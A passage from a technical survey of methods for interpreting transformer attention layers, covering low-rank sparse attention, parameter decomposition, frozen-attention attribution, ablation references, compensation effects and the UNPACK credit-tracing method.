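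It makes sense that induction worked best, because one rank-one feature can't match thousands of tokens, but a thousand features can each handle one kind of match. These included features for surnames, syllables starting with C or K, and words for directions. It therefore takes many features to describe what might be a single behaviour.

Jermyn and colleagues suspected that the rank-one design was at fault, although they couldn't rule out a problem with the training. They then turned to features whose queries and keys have several dimensions.

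### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

Lorsa, which He and colleagues introduced in 2025, simplifies the OV circuit and leaves the QK circuit at full size. Each Lorsa head reads one direction w_v from the source positions and writes one direction w_o. Its activation at position i is

z_i = Σ_j a_ij (w_v · x_j)

and its output is z_i w_o. Only the heads with the largest activations at a position contribute to the layer's output there. Queries and keys keep the original head dimension, and groups of Lorsa heads share them to save parameters.

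| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters compared with the original layer | 8 times | 8 times |

He and colleagues tried smaller QK circuits with the same total number of parameters. Performance fell sharply when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, or when there were fewer separate QK circuits than original heads. Like the trouble with QK diagonalisation, this suggests that attention patterns need several dimensions. Neither experiment proves it, since better training might improve performance with fewer dimensions.

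One Lorsa head is an induction head for the single word "you". Its QK circuit attends to an earlier "you" that followed another instance of the current word, such as "with", "thank" or "do". Its OV circuit simply reads that "you" and promotes it. The head corresponds about equally to two of Pythia's original heads.

He and colleagues also studied addition in Llama. Three Lorsa heads carry the first number to the final position in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way.

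To measure how often behaviours span several heads, they estimated how much each original head contributed to each Lorsa head in Pythia. About half of the Lorsa heads drew at least 90% of their output from one original head. A quarter needed two original heads to reach 90%, and the rest needed three or more. The main text gives a lower figure, saying that about 25% of Lorsa heads are spread across several original heads. These results are evidence of superposition in the model only if Lorsa's heads are the right units.

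When He and colleagues had a language model describe the heads and then predict their behaviour from the descriptions, Lorsa scored about as well as attention SAEs. It did better in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3, and about the same in 15.

The evidence from reconstruction is less conclusive. Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when its QK circuits started from random values, 11.2% when they started from the original heads' values, and 12.4% when those original values were kept fixed. He et al. conclude that Lorsa learns something the original QK circuits don't contain.

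The small gap also means that learned patterns predicted the output only slightly better than patterns from the original QK parameters. Lorsa's training rewards matching the layer's output, not attending to the same positions for the same reasons. Lorsa could therefore predict the output well while misrepresenting the layer's attention.

### Complete replacement models

Lorsa replaces attention layers and transcoders replace feed-forward layers, so together they cover every layer of a transformer. According to OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, the team's first complete replacement models, which combine the two, date to February 2026. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone generate graphs from one of these replacement models, built for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

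These graphs have nodes for Lorsa heads and transcoder features. Clicking on a Lorsa node shows which individual features and which query-key pairs of features contributed most to its attention score. In an ordinary attribution graph, the path from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" passes through frozen attention patterns. A complete replacement model can put a node on that path, and the node's query and key features could then show the match with "Aunt".

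The feature pairs explain why the Lorsa head attends, so they apply to the original model only if its heads attend for the same reason. Copying the original layer's output accurately isn't enough to show that they do. Researchers can test this by changing the suspected features where the original heads compute their queries or keys and seeing whether those heads' attention moves, as Kamath and colleagues did on Haiku.

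Some of the relevant chains may also be hard to find. He et al. (2025) looked for Lorsa heads that cooperate across layers, as the two heads in an induction circuit do, but their early attempts failed. Lorsa also treats each layer separately, so it can't represent a multi-layer behaviour as one unit.

### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition doesn't train a substitute for the layer. It splits the model's own weight matrices into simple parts that add up to the original. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this to every layer of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, each of which reads one direction v_c and writes one direction u_c:

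W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

The singular value decomposition has the same form, but here the subcomponents can outnumber the matrix's dimensions, and training selects them by their effect on the model's output. As few subcomponents as possible should matter on any given input, and removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, should leave the output nearly unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for the most damaging combination of removals.

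Of 38,912 available subcomponents, about 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position.

For attention, splitting the query and key matrices also splits the score. Each pair of a query subcomponent c and a key subcomponent d adds

(v_c · x_i) (u_c^h · R u_d^h) (v_d · x_j)

to the score of head h, where R is the rotation for the distance between the two positions. The directions v_c and v_d are the same for every head, while u_c^h and u_d^h are the parts of the written vectors that belong to head h. A single pair can therefore act on several heads at once, with a different strength in each. The second layer has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, which makes 720 pairs. A table of SAE feature pairs for one head can have hundreds of millions.

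One of these pairs makes heads attend to recent tokens. It has this effect in several heads besides the one in the layer that looks like a typical previous-token head. Removing the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, mostly at longer distances, and this second pair draws attention to the last boundary in the text.

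Both examples involve a query subcomponent that matters on 97% of tokens, so it works almost like a constant preference for certain distances. A third example, which depends more on content, pairs a query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" with a key subcomponent for "it", and helps the model recognise phrases like "it is". Bushnaq and colleagues note that the vast majority of attention scores in this layer seem to involve at least one subcomponent that is nearly always active. The method has therefore been tested less on the selective matching that makes attention hard to explain.

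The decomposition also reproduces the model much less accurately when it uses only the parts that supposedly matter. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| unimportant ones partly removed at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
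| only those with any importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The adversary can do far more damage. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but these results show that the "unimportant" parts can matter a great deal in certain combinations.

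None of these figures can be compared directly with Lorsa's, which measure errors in one layer's output. The comparisons with transcoders cover only feed-forward layers. Still, parameter decomposition has a clear advantage for attribution because its pairs are parts of the scores the model computes. The softmax remains, so attribution still requires comparing the scores of competing positions. The published test used a 67-million-parameter model, so it doesn't yet establish the claim, made in a May 2026 post announcing the work and also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that the approach is more or less ready for models people care about.

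*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied an earlier version of the method to a toy model of induction and found the expected circuit. The step that copies the answer needed noticeably more value subcomponents than the other steps. The proposed explanation is that the model has to distinguish 128 possible tokens at that point, which one direction can't do.

Two papers from later in 2026 develop these ideas. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) treats each rank-one part as a mechanism with a reading direction, a writing direction and a function that determines when it matters. That function can depend on the whole text, so part of the difficulty of explaining attention may move into the function. *SVD-Attention* (2026) removes any dimensions of a head's query-key matrix that real inputs don't use. If most heads use only a few dimensions, the rank problem may be smaller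 than the head dimension suggests.

### What still stands in the way

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knows how to do for an attention layer what transcoders do for a feed-forward layer, partly because nobody knows what the right units look like. They expect each unit to resemble an attention head, perhaps with a different dimension or nonlinearity, and they study ordinary heads as a stand-in.

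Heads that do several jobs seem to be the easiest obstacle to tackle. The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that handles years, long words and line breaks is a natural test case. Luger and colleagues would like someone to find weights for three separate heads, each doing one of these jobs, and show that together they reproduce the original head.

Attention superposition is less certain than the earlier experiments suggest. Luger and colleagues, who include Jermyn, suspect that it exists but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They want to see a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The recent-token pair that Bushnaq and colleagues found spans several heads, but it probably isn't such an example, because a previous-token head is easy to understand on its own.

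Even a perfect set of units might be hard to interpret. Luger and colleagues think most units may need only two to six dimensions, which researchers have some experience with, while others may need nearly as many as a whole head. They suggest that the multiple-choice head from the previous section may implement a single high-rank behaviour.

They also criticise SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa for giving every unit a one-dimensional OV circuit. Copying can involve almost any content, so these methods split it into many units. Lorsa's separate induction heads for "you", last names and abbreviations may be fragments of one behaviour. The QK circuits behind the units still have high rank.

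Another option is to retrain the model so that its attention is simpler. In one case study from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in ordinary GPT-2. The explanation applies to the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

Luger and colleagues remain optimistic about interpreting attention, because heads that illustrate most of these obstacles weren't hard to find once they had built HeadVis. They expect to need new methods to overcome the obstacles, and think these examples show what those methods have to handle.

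## Choosing a method and checking its answer

There is no accepted replacement for attention layers yet, so researchers must choose among partial methods. The choice depends mostly on how much of an effect passes through the attention weights, which they can measure before building anything that takes a lot of work or compute.

### Fix the question and the reference input

To explain a difference, we need something to compare with, usually a second prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that this reference prompt essentially defines the task in activation patching. Its experiments on multiple-choice questions use one kind of reference prompt that changes the letter of the correct option and another that changes its content.

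The same head on the same prompt can look like a pure value effect or a pure weight effect, depending on the reference prompt. In the question about the end of World War II, suppose a head attends to option (B) with weight 0.8 and adds 5 to the "B" logit per unit of weight, for a contribution of 4. If the reference prompt relabels that option as (D), the head should attend to the same place but copy a different letter. Its contribution to "B" then falls to 0 whether or not we freeze attention, which looks like a pure value effect. If the reference prompt instead moves 1945 to option (A), the weight on option (B) might fall to 0.1, leaving a contribution of 0.5. This looks like a pure weight effect, because with attention frozen the letter is still there to copy and the contribution stays at 4.

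Ablation needs a reference too, since something has to take the place of the removed activation. Common choices are zero, the average over a dataset, or the value from a randomly chosen prompt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these on one scale. For a pair of prompts with opposite answers, let m be the midpoint of a unit's two activations and Δ the partner's activation minus the original. Setting the unit to v then gives a dose of

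λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The dose is 1 at the original activation, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's activation. Suppose the original activation is 5 and the partner's is 3. Replacing the 5 with a dataset average of 4.5 gives a dose of 0.5, which removes a quarter of the difference between the prompts. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −4, which moves the activation two and a half times as far as replacing it with the partner's would. Both count as ablating the unit, but their results aren't comparable. A report should name the reference if its conclusion holds for only that one.

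### Measure the attention route, then choose

With the reference fixed, compare the edit's effect with attention free and with every later pattern frozen, as described earlier. The result decides what to do next:

- If the two effects are close, use a method that freezes attention.
- If they differ a lot, freeze one layer at a time to find the heads responsible, and break down their attention scores.
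- If both the weights and the values of those heads changed a lot, run the four combinations and report the interaction separately.

The measurement has to use the edit in question. In the earlier film review, freezing removed 89% of the learned direction's effect at "cherished", but Tanyel and Ayvaz found that it removed only 3% at "sweet" in layer 2. An average over other tasks would have been a poor estimate of either figure.

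There is no standard cut-off for "close". A sensible test is to compare the part of the effect that freezing removes with the difference one wants to explain. If freezing removes 10% of an effect, a claim that one feature contributes three times as much as another is probably safe, but a claim that it contributes 5% more isn't.

The answer can also vary within one kind of task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares patches that replace only a head's attention pattern with patches that replace only what its OV circuit writes. In three of the four conditions it lists, the OV patch reproduced more of the full effect. In the fourth, both patches had substantial effects, so an analysis with frozen attention would have missed part of the effect. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) applies the full four-run design to worked examples in a prompt and uses Shapley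 values to divide the interaction.

| Question | Method | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the heads pass on? | attribution graph with frozen attention | the edits of interest barely change attention | training transcoders, then a backward pass per target feature |
| Why did a head attend there? | score breakdown, compared across positions | the features or directions capture what the head reads | SAEs at every layer, or no training with singular directions |
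| Did weights or values cause the difference? | four-run design | tokens line up, and mixed runs behave normally | two ordinary and two mixed runs per group of heads |
| Which components deserve a closer look? | attribution patching with a recomputed softmax | effects after the attention weights are nearly linear | about four forward passes and a backward pass |
| Which prompt tokens mattered? | relevance propagation or DeltaTrace | the rule for splitting products is reasonable | one or two forward passes and a backward pass |

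Learned directions need an extra check, because training can produce a direction that moves the answer further than the model's own state does. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend first patching the whole state at the same site, both alone and together with one other region of the sentence, then keeping the setting where the site adds more. A learned effect above that level comes from the training objective and isn't stronger evidence about the site. If the whole state has no significant effect, the learned effect isn't evidence that the model uses the site. This takes at most five patched forward passes per pair of prompts, including the frozen run, and their OwnEffect library automates it.

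### States the model never meets

The four-run design combines one run's attention weights with another run's values, and that combination may not occur on any real prompt. Suppose two heads write numbers p and q, which are always equal: both are 0 on one prompt and 1 on the other. A later unit computes ReLU(p − q − 0.5), so it outputs 0 on both prompts. If a mixed run raises p to 1 and leaves q at 0, the unit outputs 0.5 and may change the answer. We would then credit the first head with an effect that never occurs in ordinary use.

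*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that common interventions often push a model's internal states outside their natural distribution. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others can produce the expected answer through computations the model doesn't normally use.

Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) tested whether anyone could tell these cases apart. They gave four language models hidden pathways built to stay inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions on subject-verb agreement and on choosing "he" or "she", and switched the pathways off to see which successes had depended on them.

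The obvious check, measuring how far the edited state lies from natural ones, failed to pick out the false successes on the pronoun task. Distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural states than the others.

Liu and Chen got better results from a check further downstream. They reran each intervention while holding later feed-forward neurons within the range they have on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove single neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, as with p and q above, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. More elaborate versions helped in some of these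 cases but weren't reliable.

In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of agreement successes did when the intervention used one kind of learned direction, which Liu and Chen had barred from the parts of the state most likely to carry the real signal. The downstream check also applies to runs that mix weights and values, but these rates don't transfer directly because the experiments edited the residual stream. An ordinary prompt that produces the same combination is also worth looking for, since its output needs no correction.

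### Compensation by other components

If a model works almost as well without a head, the head may be unimportant, or other components may be making up for its absence. Kamath and colleagues had this problem when they steered heads on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts.

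In the freeze comparison, this kind of compensation makes the frozen effect larger than the free one. A frozen-to-free ratio well above one therefore needs explaining as much as a ratio near zero.

Compensation doesn't have to involve a new response. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of it comes from components that oppose the removed signal all the time. They describe the contribution of a later component r, at dose λ of the earlier one, as a straight line:

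E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Suppose own_r is 1 and γ_r is −2. In the unedited model, where the dose λ is 1, the component contributes −1 to the answer. When λ is 0, it contributes 1. No new mechanism has activated, but to someone who compared only these two runs, the component would seem to start compensating for the removed head. If that head had contributed 4, the logit would fall by only 2.

They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They examined 81 later directions, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at doses in between, depending on the model. On the two-name task in GPT-2, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal. The linear relationship holds only within the natural range of activations, and most of the evidence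 comes from a single task.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates two sources of repair after heads that retrieve an answer are removed: heads that normally suppress the answer suppress it less, and the remaining components contribute more. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the added contributions supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. This figure doesn't refute Ahmad and colleagues, even though it looks like evidence of an active response, because a component with a fixed negative slope can also switch from lowering the answer's logit to raising it.

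*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that patching one head generally can't tell us whether that head would have the same effect after a change elsewhere in the model, and recommends running the omitted interventions as well. For two heads, that means patching the other head alone and then both together. If each patch alone lowers a logit by 0.2 and the two together lower it by 3, each head compensates when only the other is patched, so the single-head results understate their importance.

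*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single patching effect already includes interactions with other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations, and become negligible where the model is nearly linear between them. Repeating the edit at half strength is therefore a quick test. In the worked example with an increase of 5.1, moving the weights and values halfway gives 2.175 instead of half the increase, 2.55, and the shortfall comes entirely from the interaction.

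### From one layer to the output

An exact split of a head's output doesn't give an exact split of the model's answer. Huang and colleagues still use a gradient to approximate the later layers. In one set of 256 edits, their estimate was off by an average of 0.006 logits when only the keys changed and 0.002 when only the values changed, even though neither case involves an interaction. The measured interaction averaged 0.084 logits, and the estimate of it was off by 0.007. The accuracy is good, but all the error arose after the layer that the formula describes.

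Running a few of the edits exactly, including some on low-ranked components, will show whether the estimates can be trusted. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the gradient and describes Guided-AP, a method that learns the gradient's systematic errors from a few exact measurements.

Attribution graphs face the same problem over many layers. For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, and compared the change in each later feature with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. Since the comparison ignores signs, it shows that the graphs are fairly good at identifying which features affect which, but not that they correctly predict whether an effect is positive or negative.

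Ameisen and colleagues compared the local replacement model with the original. One layer after a perturbation, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Over further layers, the direction of the change gradually became less accurate, while its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. They suspect that the frozen normalisation is responsible. They conclude that the graphs predict effects reasonably well a few layers later, but much worse many layers later.

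Setting a feature to zero often barely changes the answer, which is another sign that some of the mechanism is missing. To change it, Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set features to negative multiples of their original values. An edge that spans a few layers is therefore a reasonable hypothesis. These tests kept attention frozen, however, so a long chain of edges needs an intervention at its far end with attention free to respond.

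### UNPACK: one scheme for both kinds of layer

All these checks assume that attention needs special treatment. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) makes the strongest case against that assumption with a method called UNPACK. The method extends the view of feed-forward layers as memories to attention layers, writing both as φ(S)U, where S holds scores, φ turns them into strengths, and U holds the values to add up.

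| | Attention head | Feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| S | query-key scores | match between the input and each unit |
| φ | softmax | ReLU or a similar function |
| U | value vectors, which depend on the input | output vectors, which are parameters |

UNPACK starts with each component's direct contribution to a logit and works backwards. It divides a head's credit among source positions and a feed-forward layer's credit among units. Each share then goes to the earlier components that produced the corresponding score. The fullest version splits the credit at each attention step equally among the keys, queries and values. This repeats until all the credit reaches the input tokens. UNPACK needs one forward pass and no gradients, second prompt or extra training.

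Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on the two-name task, where the sentence repeats "John" and the right answer is "Mary". In GPT-2, "Mary" received the most credit on 97% of 100 prompts, but only 21% when credit followed only the keys. In Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, "Mary" received the most credit on every prompt. In at least 95% of traces, UNPACK also recovered three known connections between groups of GPT-2 heads, including whether each ran through keys, queries or values.

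When heads copy names, a method can easily credit "Mary" for the answer "Mary", so the logit for "John" was also traced. The first "John" received 22% of the positive credit and the second only 7%. By comparison, an unrepeated name in the second position received 24% for its own logit. Simple copying wouldn't explain this difference, so the method had picked up the mechanism that suppresses a repeated name.

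Chen and colleagues tested their scores against ablation in five Pythia models. They scored how strongly each component influences later layers, then removed some components from the input of either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers and measured the rise in perplexity. Among components from the same layer, the rank correlation between the score and the rise in perplexity was 0.86 to 0.96 for feed-forward layers and 0.72 to 0.86 for attention layers. The correlation was lower for attention in every model. They attribute this to a less direct effect, since a component has to change the attention pattern before it can change anything else. Another likely reason is that the influence score for attention counts only keys, while the ablation also altered the queries and values.

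This experiment supports the strength scores averaged over 1,000 sentences. It doesn't test the backward division of credit on a single prompt, and that division depends on several conventions. For instance, a component that raises the score of every source position equally still receives credit, although this doesn't change the softmax output.

Another convention handles contributions that cancel. If two components contribute 5 and −4 to a score, dividing each by their sum of 1 would multiply the credit several times over. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions, which is 7.2 here. The shares become 0.69 and −0.56, so only 0.14 of the credit remains. In a check on ten prompts, "Mary" outranked the second "John" on only half of them without this floor. The rankings were stable for any multiplier of 0.2 or more.

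Contribution and causal effect also differ, for the reasons given earlier. Chen and colleagues say that UNPACK describes what the model computed and doesn't predict what it would compute after a change. If a head contributes 4 but removing it lowers the output by only 2, because another component stops opposing it, UNPACK still counts its contribution as 4. Early heads and feed-forward layers can also have large totals just because many paths run through them.

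UNPACK makes a good case that one procedure can trace credit through both attention and feed-forward layers, at least on a task whose circuit is already known. Its case that the two can be handled alike is weaker, because attention needed three branches where a feed-forward layer needed one, and Chen and colleagues fixed the split of credit among the three in advance. Queries and keys together get two-thirds of the credit at every attention step, whether freezing the attention pattern would remove 3% of the effect or 89%.
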